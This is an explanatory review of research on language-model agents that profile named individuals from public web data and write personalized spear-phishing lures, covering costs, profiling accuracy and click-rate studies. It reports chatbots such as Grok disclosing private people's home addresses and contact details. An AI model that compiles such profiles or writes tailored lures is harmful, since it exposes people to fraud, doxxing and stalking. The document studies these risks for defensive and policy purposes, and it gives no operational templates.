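# Automated reconnaissance on individuals and AI-personalized spear-phishing

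## Phishing, spear-phishing and the cost of tailoring

Phishing is online fraud in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get its recipient to click a link, reveal a password or send money. Most phishing messages are emails, and most are sent in bulk with the same text for everyone. Spear-phishing takes more work because the attacker writes for one person or a small group and uses facts about them. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, gives the example of the 2014 Sony breach, in which hackers affiliated with the North Korean government got in by spear-phishing the company's executives. Estimates of the damage range from $70 million to $100 million.

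Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write such messages, and those that can search the web can also look up the facts. Researchers have been trying to measure how much difference that makes.

A phishing message is called a lure. An attacker can send the same generic lure to many people or tailor one to a single person. To tailor a lure, the attacker first gathers public information about the target, which security researchers call reconnaissance or open-source intelligence (OSINT), and condenses it into a summary called a profile. When this work is automated, it is usually done by an agent, which is a language model that calls tools such as web search in a loop until it marks the task complete.

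Nora Feld, an invented person, plays the viola in an amateur orchestra whose website lists its members and spring programme. A generic lure might tell her and two million other people to click a link to release a parcel, which she may not be expecting. A tailored lure might ask her to click a link to check the viola parts for the spring concert, and would name the piece. The tailored lure relates to something Nora is already doing, but somebody has to find the orchestra's website before writing it.

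Lures are usually measured by their click rate, the share of recipients who open the link. The rate depends heavily on which recipients are counted. Cisco, which sells email security, gives an example based on its own estimates in *Email Attacks* (2011). An attacker sends one million generic messages. Filters block 99% of them, so 10,000 arrive. Recipients open 300, and 15 people click. The click rate is 5% of messages opened, 0.15% of messages delivered and 0.0015% of messages sent. Cisco assumes that half of those who click become victims. This 50% is the conversion rate, the probability that a click leads to a loss for the victim or a gain for the attacker.

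### Reach against tailoring

Tailoring can make each message much more effective. In a 2005 experiment reported in *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues sent students at Indiana University a message leading to a page that asked for their university password. When the message seemed to come from a stranger with a university address, 16% entered a valid password. When it seemed to come from a friend, whose name the researchers had collected from social networking sites, 72% did. These rates are high, especially since entering a password is a stricter test than clicking a link. But the researchers chose their targets partly for how much they had disclosed online, and the only personal fact they used was a friend's name.

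Spear-phishing was labour-intensive for attackers. According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the most advanced attacks required someone skilled to choose a target worth the effort, research that person's social and professional circle, and write a message that was plausible within it. Bulk phishing skips these steps and relies on reaching many people.

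Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, put the trade-off into arithmetic. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of people attacked less than doubles the cost. Bulk email is scalable; anything that needs effort for each target is not. The attacker's reward is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y the share who succumb (the yield) and V the average value taken from each victim. If two attackers spend the same money, the one who tailors keeps up with the one who sends in bulk only when

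> Y(tailored) / Y(bulk) ≥ [N(bulk) / N(tailored)] × [V(bulk) / V(tailored)]

So if victims are worth the same to both, the tailored lure must be more persuasive by the same factor by which it reaches fewer people. Herley took a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, and assumed that it broke even. For the same money, an attacker who spends one hour per target, valued at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people, a gap in reach of about 900,000 to one. Herley compared gaps of this size with the Indiana result, a 4.5-fold gain from personalization, and judged that the gain was of little help.

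The comparison somewhat understates the advantage of tailoring, because real bulk email has a far lower success rate than the 16% in Indiana. Herley cites a yield of about 8 in 100 million for one type of spam, and allows that a skilled attacker might improve on rates that low by far more than 4.5 times. Attackers were still safer targeting people with more to lose. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker who must pick rich targets ignores nearly everybody. On this account, most people escaped tailored lures because they were not worth the hour of work, and their own caution mattered little. Cisco's example follows the same logic. Its 1,000 tailored messages cost five times as much as a million generic ones and catch two victims instead of eight, so the campaign is profitable only because Cisco values each of the two at 40 times as much.

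Personalizing messages in bulk could be profitable only if it was entirely automatic and nearly free. At the returns of that spam campaign, Herley put the limit on the added cost at $0.00002 per message. Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, still classed spear-phishing that draws on facts about the target as non-scalable.

### The claim that language models remove the trade-off

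Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would ease the "tradeoff between the scale and efficacy of attacks". They argued that once machines could do some of the research and writing, more people would be able to carry out spear-phishing, and attackers would become less selective about targets. Attackers might not need to speak their target's language. Later writers have made the point more strongly. According to *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), AI-generated phishing can combine personalization with speed and scale. The strongest version of the claim is that everybody can now receive the kind of message that only executives used to get.

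Spear-phishing at scale is practical only if a machine can tailor each message for almost nothing and the messages persuade people about as well as a skilled person's would. Anyone with access to a model can easily measure the cost. Measuring persuasiveness requires sending deceptive messages to people and seeing what they do, which is slow and needs ethical approval. Early work therefore has more evidence on cost than on persuasiveness.

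### Early experiments

The first attempt at automated tailoring predates modern language models. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, Seymour and Tully (2016) built a tool that selected promising targets on Twitter, picked a topic from each target's past posts and generated a short post on it with a link. They wanted to combine the reach of bulk phishing with the success rate of spear-phishing. Twitter suited this because its users tolerated clumsy English. In a test on 90 users, they reported a success rate of 30% to 66%, compared with 5% to 14% for earlier bulk campaigns.

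Their follow-up paper, *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (2018), explains why that range is wide. All 90 links received a visit, but many of the visitors were automated crawlers, which social media sites use to check links. For 30% of the links, the visit came through Twitter's own web application, and Seymour and Tully took these visitors to be people. For a further 36%, it came from countries where they thought such crawlers unlikely. They trusted the 30% figure, and the 66% figure includes these less certain visits. The comparison with bulk campaigns is also loose, since those campaigns used email and did not select recipients who looked susceptible.

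The 2018 paper also describes a two-hour test in which the tool and a person each posted lures to as many targets as they could. The tool reached 819 people and drew at most 275 clicks, while the person reached 129 and drew at most 49. Based on these totals, Seymour and Tully wrote that their system outperformed humans, but its maximum click rate per message was 34%, compared with 38% for the person. Neither was at its best, because the tool ran without its scheduling feature, which lowered its rate, and the person sent pre-built messages aimed at a group. The test shows a sixfold gain in speed but no visible gain in persuasion.

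Hazell's 2023 study used large language models to tailor phishing emails and answered much of the question of cost. Hazell collected the Wikipedia page of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 condense each page into a biography, and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate a tailored email for each of more than 600 MPs. An email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and needed only a few hours for the main steps. These costs are far below the hour at the minimum wage in Herley's arithmetic, though even one cent is 500 times Herley's limit of $0.00002. That limit reflects the low revenue of one spam campaign, however, and an attacker seeking bank passwords could presumably afford more. Hazell concluded only that the difference in effort between phishing and spear-phishing had narrowed.

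Hazell sent none of the emails, so it is not known whether any MP would have clicked. The evidence for their quality is a reading of samples. GPT-4 made more use of an MP's background in these than GPT-3.5 did, but Hazell admits that parts of the samples were exaggerated or contrived.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) recruited 112 people on and around a university campus, divided them at random into four groups of about 28, and emailed each group a different offer of a Starbucks gift card. The control group received an existing phishing email from the web. GPT-4 generated the second group's email. People wrote the third group's email using the V-Triad, a framework for designing deceptive messages that look legitimate, make sense for the recipient to get, and behave as the recipient expects. The fourth group's email combined GPT-4 with the V-Triad.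 Anyone who did not click got the same email again three days later.

| Origin of the lure | Click rate, all participants | Click rate, active participants only |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email (control) | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| People using the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 combined with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

The right-hand column excludes people who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up message, assuming that they were not reading their email. This is reasonable, but it can only raise the rates, because everyone who clicked is still counted. The exclusion matters most for the combined lure, where it removes nearly half the group. Heiding and colleagues concluded that the combination did as well as the human approach or better. That is true in the right-hand column, but among all participants the combination did much worse, 43% against 69%. With groups this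 small, it is safest to treat the question as unsettled.

The gap between GPT-4 alone and people using the V-Triad is too large to be explained by the size of the groups, but some of it may come from presentation. The V-Triad email included a logo and the name of the recipients' university. The GPT-4 email had neither, though the researchers say a small change to their request would have fixed this. All the rates are probably higher than an attacker would see, because participants had signed up for a study that promised them targeted marketing emails and so had reason to expect something like a gift card offer.

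The experiment was a limited test of spear-phishing. Participants supplied the facts themselves in a sign-up survey, and because their answers had little in common, the researchers chose one brand for everybody. People within a group got essentially the same email. The time estimates have a similar weakness. Heiding and colleagues estimated that preparing tailored lures by hand for all 112 people took 590 minutes, compared with 127 minutes for GPT-4 with the V-Triad and 15 for a generic lure. But the journal version, *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (2024), explains that the 590 minutes are based on how long participants took to complete the survey, which stood in for the attacker's research. The researchers left automated information gathering to a future study.

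By the end of 2023, there was good evidence that a model could write a tailored lure for cents. The evidence that its lures worked less well than a skilled person's was thin and came from a model long since superseded. In none of these studies did an agent search the open web for facts about a named person, write to that person and wait for the click. Later field experiments came closer, including the follow-up by Heiding and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), and a trial at a large university. Even so, in February 2026 *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* treated the low cost of tailored messages as established and raised their effectiveness as the next question. The question is how well the automated process works on real people, from the first search to the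 click and the loss of money.

The other question is whether any developer measures how well its models can write spear-phishing messages that work. Developers of the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they name the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds for cyber risk and found that they mostly concern breaking into computer systems and discovering flaws in software, whereas a message to Nora Feld about the viola parts does neither.

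## How an agent finds and assembles facts about a named person

An attacker who wants to write to Nora Feld about the viola parts must first find out that she plays the viola. When done by hand, this research takes longer than writing the email. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues timed two members of their own team for *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). The two spent an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds researching each target and another 10 minutes writing the email. They timed only four targets, but the figure is more reliable than the survey-based estimate from the 2023 experiment. Their agent did the research and the writing for about four cents per email.

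### From a starting point to a profile

An agent can start from a name, a name and an employer, or an email address, and the choice affects how many errors it makes later. If the target is a viola player named Nora Feld, an agent that has only her name might not be able to tell her from a dentist of the same name in another city. Knowing her employer leaves fewer candidates. An email address belongs to one person, so a page that prints hers almost certainly relates to her, but many pages about her will leave it out. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) profiled staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig, starting from email addresses alone and giving more weight to pages that contained the address.

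The agent next queries a search engine, which returns links with a short extract from each page, called a snippet. It can rely on the snippets, or open the pages and follow links from there. It can also use what it learns to choose further searches. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this over several rounds, to audit how much a stranger can find out about someone. If it has learned that someone studied computer science, it may look for them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. More searching does not help if there is little about the person online. If Nora's orchestra did not list its members, the agent would probably never connect her with the viola.

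The agent has to decide whether each page concerns the right person. A mistake is hard to spot afterwards, because everything on the page may be true of someone else with the same name. It can also lead to more mistakes, since an agent that confuses Nora Feld the viola player with a dentist of the same name will go on to search for dental practices. Chen and colleagues limit this by giving the model the original name and affiliation again at every step.

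Even a page about the right person contains menus, footers and other people's details. The model has to pick out the parts that concern Nora, which is difficult when a staff directory lists dozens of names and phone numbers side by side. The information may also be out of date. Nora might have left the orchestra after the concert that its website still advertises. Chen and colleagues' agent replaces a fact when it finds a more recent one and deletes a fact that new evidence contradicts, but this works only if someone has posted the newer information online.

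An agent also needs a rule for when to stop, because it can always run another search. Heiding and colleagues' agent stopped once it had enough good material, usually after two to five sources. Czybik and colleagues used the first five search results for every address. A fixed limit keeps the amount of searching predictable, but it may miss part of a long record, and for someone who appears on only two pages, the other three results may be about someone else.

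Models also differ in how soon they stop searching. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) had agents look for the names of students who worked with particular professors. When a professor's website had no obvious list, OpenAI's GPT-4o tried links that might lead to one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to stop and report that there was no list, and it missed the students on 10% of the websites.

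Finally, a model condenses the collected text into a profile, and it can blur or invent details in the process. Czybik and colleagues found that some of their profiles mixed up people with similar names or fell back on vague phrases. They also compared the words in each profile with those in its source text, and long profiles overlapped much less with their sources than short ones did. They concluded that a model with a lot of material rephrases more and risks dropping details or speculating. But they sorted people into low, medium and high information by the length of the finished profile, so someone with a thin record and a padded profile would count as high. Some of the long profiles may therefore have diverged from their sources because the model had too little material.

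### How often the profile is right

In a 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o to search for information about people and graded the resulting profiles themselves. They judged 88% of the profiles correct and sufficient. In 8%, the agent had found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it had described someone else. These grades could apply to at most 51 AI-written emails, so the 4% is one or two people.

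The agent started from the affiliation and main field that participants gave when they signed up, such as studying computer science at Stanford. The researchers say this made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common. Recruiting on and around university campuses also helped, because people there tend to have a public record. An attacker with only a list of names should expect more than 4% of the profiles to describe the wrong person.

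"Sufficient" is also a modest standard. It presumably means enough for the email the researchers had in mind, so a profile could meet it while missing most of what is online about the person. This is the right standard for phishing, because a lure may need only one good fact, but the 88% cannot be compared directly with studies that count individual facts.

### Precision and recall in a search for contact details

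Kim and colleagues gave agents the names of ten leading universities and had them list the computer science professors at each one. The agents then looked for each professor's email address, phone number, office and personal web page.

They ran the models under three conditions. With no web access, a model could use only what it had absorbed in training, and it did badly on offices and phone numbers in particular. With search only, it saw Google's results but could not open the pages. This helped, but the snippets often ran several professors' details together, which led to errors in the contact information. With search and navigation, the model could open pages and follow their links and buttons, and it did much better:

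| Found with search and navigation | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professors correctly named | 570 | 612 |
| Email address | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page | 77.7% | 92.0% |
| Phone number | 71.4% | 62.4% |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused the task under every condition.

Two standard measures help in reading such results:

> precision = correct items returned / all items returned
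>
> recall = correct items returned / all correct items that exist

An agent can raise its recall by guessing freely, but this lowers its precision. Claude guessed this way when it had no web access, returning 1,384 names, of which 795 belonged to computer science professors, a precision of 0.574. Its recall was higher than with web navigation, when it found 612 professors, but an attacker using the longer list would have had no way to tell which 589 names were wrong.

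Recall for professors is unknown because there was no complete list to compare with. Students could be checked against a list, because many professors name their group members on their websites. Kim and colleagues took 50 professors whose web pages the agents had already found and checked the students' names against those pages. Claude with navigation scored above 0.9 on both measures, and neither of the other conditions came close to doing so on both.

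The study's most quoted figure, 95.9% for email addresses, is the share of the 570 professors on GPT-4o's list for whom the agent found the right address, although Kim and colleagues call it precision. Multiplying the percentages in the table by 570 supports this reading, because it gives an average of about 497 correct items for each kind of detail, which is the average the study reports. Because details such as phone numbers change and models do not always give the same answer, the researchers queried the model five times about each person and counted a success if any of the five answers was right. An attacker who asked only once would get fewer correct details, and one who asked five times and got three different phone numbers would not know which was right.

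In the study by Kim and colleagues, the agent that could only search took about 9 seconds and cost about 2 cents per person. The agent that could also navigate had the best accuracy, 95.9%, so an attacker might need more time or money to match it.

### More recent research agents

The test by Chen and colleagues covers newer models and much more than contact details. They studied 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, with their consent, and gave each system only a person's full name and main affiliation. People then checked every fact that came back. The table shows GPT-4o with increasing amounts of help, then the purpose-built agent running on two other models, then human experts.

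| System | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 3.7 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o, search | 7.6 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o, search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Purpose-built agent, GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Purpose-built agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Purpose-built agent, GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |
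| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Without search, GPT-4o got nothing right, even about people with published papers. Search and reasoning raised accuracy to 92%. The purpose-built agent was no more accurate, but it returned nearly eight times as many facts. The profiles are so long that even at 93% accuracy, one with 96 facts contains about seven false ones. The GPT-4.1 profiles contained about 21 false facts.

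Even with ordinary web search, DeepSeek V3, Doubao 1.5 Pro and Qwen3 Coder were right less than 10% of the time. The researchers also tried several "deep research" products, which spend longer searching and reading before they write a report. Doubao's returned 7 facts per person, 57% of them correct. Meta AI's returned 18, but fewer than 1% were correct, so a profile's length was not a reliable sign of its accuracy.

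Chen and colleagues conclude that their agent surpasses human experts. It found more facts, but the experts made no mistakes, and with Gemini the agent took slightly longer than they did. It cost up to $3 per person, far less than an expert's time but more than a hundred times the 2 cents in the earlier study. An attacker writing to thousands of people might well choose the cheaper search, since writing Nora a lure about viola parts does not require another 95 facts about her. The agent also inferred some of the facts by combining sources, so the totals overstate how much was published outright.

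A second test used 30 volunteers with more varied backgrounds, who checked the facts about themselves. The agent, running on GPT-4.1, found an average of 68 facts per person in about six minutes. The volunteers confirmed 92% of the facts but only 70% of the links. GPT-4.1 did better here than on the conference authors, even though they should have been easier to research. One reason may be that the volunteers could confirm things that an outside checker could not. In one case the agent followed a link from a volunteer's homepage to a social media account about hobbies, then used the dates and places of the posts to work out the location of the family home, which the volunteer confirmed.

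The newest models in these tests date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. But the choice of participants probably inflated the results. Chen and colleagues say half of their main participants were scholars, and they treat the amount of information they found as a likely upper bound.

### Who can be found at all

Universities routinely list their staff online, so academics are unusually easy to profile, and most of the accuracy figures are for them. But many university employees have little public information online. Czybik and colleagues studied 7,741 university employees in Braunschweig, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. They could link 4,010 of the email addresses, or 51.8%, to public information. The other 3,731 people could receive only generic lures in the experiment that followed.

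That share depends on the starting point. Someone who is well known under their own name, but whose work address appears nowhere online, would count as having no public information. An attacker who searched by name and employer would probably find more people but also mistake more of them for someone else. The 51.8% also measures whether there was anything to find. Czybik and colleagues don't report how many of the profiles were accurate. They used small models on their own hardware, as an attacker who wanted to avoid notice might. In a small trial with people who had consented, ChatGPT wrote better profiles.

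The limited evidence suggests that people outside universities are harder to find. In a separate part of their study, Kim and colleagues asked 60 people to judge emails that models had written to them, starting from only their email address. Of the 27 who worked outside academia, as many as 11 said that nothing in an email matched them, even when the model had searched the web. At most four of the 33 academic researchers said the same. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how much universities and laboratories publish about their members.

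People have little control over what an agent can find about them. Three-quarters of the volunteers in the second test by Chen and colleagues discovered information about themselves that someone had published without their consent. A person with no staff page may still appear in the databases of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records such as addresses and phone numbers.

Researchers have seldom tested how well AI assistants find private individuals. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) found that only 0.2% of the published work it surveyed dealt with models gathering scattered public facts about individuals. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, reports that a group at the university is now studying the problem. A journalist has run the most detailed such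 test so far.

Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, gave the free version of xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Ten queries produced the person's current home address, seven an old home address and four a work address. In about a dozen cases Grok returned the details of other people, often a list of those with similar names. It declined only once, whereas ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests. Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and the names of relatives without being asked. Harrison Dupré thinks it was combining people-search databases with social media and workplace pages. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, also connects the disclosures to data brokers.

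Given only a name in this test, Grok produced the wrong person about a third of the time, compared with 4% for the agent that Heiding and colleagues had told where each person worked or studied. The systems and tasks differed, so the size of the gap means little, but a name alone is clearly a poor identifier. An attacker who already has a customer list or a staff directory avoids much of this problem.

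Other assistants do not always decline. In May 2026, Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* described how ChatGPT had disclosed a reporter's real but outdated address and phone number. An outdated address is less dangerous to its former resident, and it could also reveal that a phishing email is fake. Even a current address is more useful to a stalker than to a phisher. Nora's street would help an attacker pose as a delivery company but would not lead them to the viola parts.

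## How a profile becomes a message and what tailoring adds

A profile of Nora Feld is only a list of facts. To turn it into a lure, a model has to choose a pretext (an invented reason for writing) and then write the message. Even without a profile, the model can write fluently and avoid the spelling mistakes and odd phrases that used to give phishing away. With a profile, it can also tailor the message to the reader. Studies often measure the effects of fluency and tailoring together.

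An experimenter can measure the effect of the writing by giving a person and a model the same facts about a target and comparing their lures, and the effect of tailoring by varying how many facts one model gets. If the writer and the facts both change, the result could be due to either.

### Levels of personalization

Heiding and colleagues sort lures into three levels of personalization. At the lowest level, the attacker knows nothing specific about the recipient and may guess wrong, for example by offering a gift card for a shop the recipient never visits. A semi-personalized lure draws on where someone works or studies and in what field. A hyper-personalized lure draws on their latest projects, their interests or the people they work with. The parcel lure sent to Nora is at the lowest level. A lure about amateur orchestras in general would be semi-personalized, and one about the viola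 parts for a named piece would be hyper-personalized. By Heiding and colleagues' count, most earlier experiments used semi-personalized lures.

A relevant message is less suspicious because people seldom investigate an email before acting on it. They mostly notice whether it fits what they were expecting and whether the apparent sender would send it. Personal facts also make the sender seem genuine. If Nora assumes that only people in the orchestra know what she is rehearsing, she may take the name of the piece as evidence that one of them wrote to her, even though the programme is on the website.

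Participants' explanations partly support this account. When Heiding and colleagues asked people why they had trusted or distrusted a lure, about 40% of those who received a hyper-personalized, AI-written one cited the personal content as a reason for trust. About 20% did so for a semi-personalized lure from human experts, and nobody did for the control email. But the experts' lure drew about as many clicks as the AI's, so people may appreciate a personal detail without basing their decision on it. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, because the researchers had to use their own domain, and tailoring a message doesn't make an unfamiliar address familiar.

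### Fluent writing without tailoring

The largest comparison of human and AI authors used lures with almost no tailoring. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested 9,129 employees of a large public university, including student workers. Lateral phishing comes from inside an organization, usually through an account the attacker has taken over. The university's security team imitated this by letting the messages bypass its filters and giving them internal senders.

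GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote lures from the same instructions. The researchers then made small changes to the professional's drafts so that both versions matched in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalization. In the three scenarios, a supervisor asked for information about professional development, the university invited people to reserve solar eclipse glasses, and an employee the recipient did not know offered remote work. Each employee received one lure, and the texts were generic apart from details such as names. The click rates are percentages of messages sent.

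| Scenario | Human author | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.67% | 21.34% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.66% | 10.34% |
| Job offer | 4.47% | 4.84% |
| All lures | 10.92% | 12.15% |

Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic is 1.84 and the usual 5% threshold requires about 1.96, so this looks more like a tie. The share of people who entered data was also close, at 4.77% for the human lures and 5.38% for GPT-4's. A tie with a professional writer is still a good result for a model released in 2023.

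GPT-4 was clearly ahead only in the eclipse glasses scenario. Each author wrote one text per scenario, so this result rests on just two emails, and another pair might have reversed it.

The scenario affected clicks much more than the author did. About 21.5% of recipients clicked on the supervisor's request and 4.7% on the job offer. The two scenarios differed in both sender and subject, so either could explain the difference.

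The results for supervisors suggest that relevance was part of it. Of the 444 supervisors who received the job offer, only three clicked, presumably because they already had better jobs. But 13.7% of supervisors clicked on the eclipse lures, compared with 8.4% across the university, so they weren't simply more careful. The same message can be relevant to one group and irrelevant to another, and an attacker who knows which group someone belongs to can choose a message that fits.

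Bethany and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that the internal address had influenced them averaged 4.77, compared with 4.35 for relevance to their interests and 3.43 for urgency. The respondents were a small, self-selected group, and there was no matching questionnaire for people who ignored the lures. Some respondents had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day, so the generic lure happened to fit them. Anyone who sends thousands of generic messages will get a few such matches by chance, and tailoring is a way to create them deliberately.

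A later trial, *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025), tested employees of three organizations with a conventional lure, a lure containing a QR code, and one written with the help of a language model. The model used public information about the employer, so its lure was tailored to the company but not to individual employees. Comparing it with the conventional lure therefore measures the combined effect of company knowledge and writing quality.

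*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, a pilot study at Brigham Young University published in a journal in August 2026, compared personalized text messages written by GPT-4 and by student volunteers. Both wrote to 25 people, using what those people had disclosed about their jobs, hobbies and social media posts. Each person ranked 12 messages from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would click. They said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students'.

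With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. The students were also novices working under time pressure, so they were much easier to match than a communications professional. When the participants guessed which messages GPT-4 had written, they did no better than chance. They were more willing to click on messages about their jobs than on those about hobbies or social media, so some personal facts are apparently more useful to an attacker than others.

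### Adding facts about the recipient

The clearest test of tailoring uses the same model to write every message and varies how much detail about the recipient each one includes. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, recruited 180 working adults in the United States for an online survey and told them they would be judging simulated phishing. Participants entered their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, along with a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then generated eight lures for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each lure was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

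| Facts given to the model | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The most personalized lures scored nearly 8 points higher than the least personalized, a modest gain given that individual ratings typically varied by about 30 points. The share of people who would open the link was 11 percentage points higher at the top level than at the bottom, a clear difference, but the smaller increases at the two middle levels could be due to chance. Even the least personalized lures named the employer, so the survey did not measure how much that detail adds to a fully generic message.

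The top level was also the only one at which the model had a coworker's name. In 300 of the 358 lures at that level, a named sender mentioned the coworker, and people said they would open 47.3% of these. Francia and colleagues point out that having the name only at the top level makes it impossible to separate its effect from the effect of more detail in general.

Their figures allow a rough check. Subtracting those 300 lures from the top level leaves 58, of which people would have opened about 12, or 21%. That is lower than the rate for lures that named only the employer, which suggests that the coworker reference, or something that went with it, accounted for the gain at the top level. But 58 lures is a small sample, and the model chose which ones to write differently, so these 58 may have been weaker for other reasons. Some may have come from a department instead of a person, for example.

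More detail also gave the model more chances to make mistakes. Participants explained what had made their most and least convincing lures believable or suspicious, and about a third of their comments on personal content were negative. One person's lure mentioned lesson plans, which that person never writes, and another's referred to an events team that did not exist at their workplace. Others found the details too vague. Of the 62 comments on the use of email, 58 were negative, often because a real colleague would have phoned or used a workplace chat. If Nora's orchestra arranges everything in a group chat, an email about the viola parts would seem odd even if its details were accurate.

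GPT-4o made these mistakes, adding details that did not fit, even though the participants had supplied the facts themselves. An attacker relying on an agent's profile would have these errors as well as the ones from reconnaissance, so the survey probably shows tailoring at its most accurate.

Tailoring also changed what people would do instead of opening the link. At every level of tailoring, about half of those who would not open it would investigate. Among the rest, deleting became more common and reporting less common as tailoring increased. Counting all lures, including those people would open, the share they would report fell from about 25% at the lowest level to 16% at the highest. This drop could matter to an employer as much as the clicks do, because employers can use reports to warn other staff.

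The text-message pilot and this email survey are easy to confuse because the survey's four authors all worked on the pilot and the two came out within weeks of each other. Press coverage from September 2026 that mentions 180 workers and levels of workplace detail describes the survey. The comparison of GPT-4 with student authors comes from the pilot, which had 25 people.

### What web search added, and a misreported figure

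Kim and colleagues studied facts that a model finds itself. In the email part of their study, 60 people each read seven emails generated by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said in a questionnaire what they would do if they received them. Some emails came from agents that could search the web, and others from the same models without search. Unlike the survey by Francia and colleagues, the questionnaire let participants answer that they would do nothing.

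According to the abstract, the agents "boosted" the click rate by 46.67%. This is a mistake. The figure is the share of participants, 28 out of 60, who said they would click on one particular kind of email, so it is a level and not an increase. The body of the paper correctly gives it as a share of participants but describes them as clicking, when they were only answering a question. The relevant comparisons are these:

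| Email | Would click | Would move to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no search | 21.67% | 40.00% |
| Claude, search | 26.67% | 23.33% |
| Claude, search, sender from another institution | 46.67% | 8.33% |
| GPT-4o, no search | 10.00% | 43.33% |
| GPT-4o, search | 20.00% | 43.33% |

The 46.67% figure is for Claude with web search and a sender from outside the recipient's institution. The same agent scored 26.67% with no instruction about the sender's institution, so the outside sender was associated with an increase of 20 percentage points, or 12 people. Web search alone added 5 points (three people) for Claude and 10 points (six people) for GPT-4o. For Claude, the clearer effect of web search was that fewer people would move the email to spam and more would leave it alone.

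In these results, the choice of sender had a larger effect than the research on recipients. Kim and colleagues suggest that people know the addresses used at their own institution and are less able to spot a false one from elsewhere. This is consistent with the trial at the large university, where people trusted internal addresses, because those messages appeared to come from genuine addresses. The emails in this study used invented imitations, and employees can easily recognize a poor imitation of an internal address.

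The facts still helped somewhat, because participants were more likely to believe an email that matched their specific expertise, and emails from the searching agents did this more often. But when participants explained why they thought an email was phishing, they mentioned information about the sender in 62% of cases and content related to their expertise in 32%.

### Why a stated intention is weaker evidence than a click

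Most of the evidence on tailoring in this section comes from people saying what they would do, and their answers could be wrong in either direction. People who know they are judging phishing will probably look harder for flaws than they would on a working day. Some university employees who entered data in the trial by Bethany and colleagues said they had been busy and stressed and had followed the instructions without thinking further.

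On the other hand, a survey gets people to read every message, while recipients at the university opened only about half of theirs. Saying in a questionnaire that you would click a link also has no consequences. Of the 16 people who told Kim and colleagues that they would click on the email from Claude with search, eight thought it was phishing or were unsure whether it was genuine. Some may have been curious, and it is hard to know whether they would have clicked if the email had arrived in their inbox.

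The available answers also affect the results. Francia and colleagues gave participants no option to ignore a message, so everybody had to choose between opening, investigating, deleting or reporting it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, doing nothing was the most common response to the email from Claude with search, at 43%. Some of the people who chose to investigate in the survey by Francia and colleagues might have done nothing with a real email.

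Survey participants also judge the email without warning banners or colleagues to consult. A coworker's name may make a lure more convincing in a survey, but at work the recipient can ask that coworker about it. At the smallest company studied by Weinz and colleagues, which had no security team, 11 employees contacted the IT managers after the researchers had sent about 60 simulated phishing emails.

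Researchers still have good reasons to use surveys. Testing the top level of personalization in real inboxes would mean deceiving people with the names of their coworkers, who have not agreed to take part. Kim and colleagues also wanted participants from many workplaces. Their survey covered 25 organizations, and a field trial would usually need each employer's cooperation.

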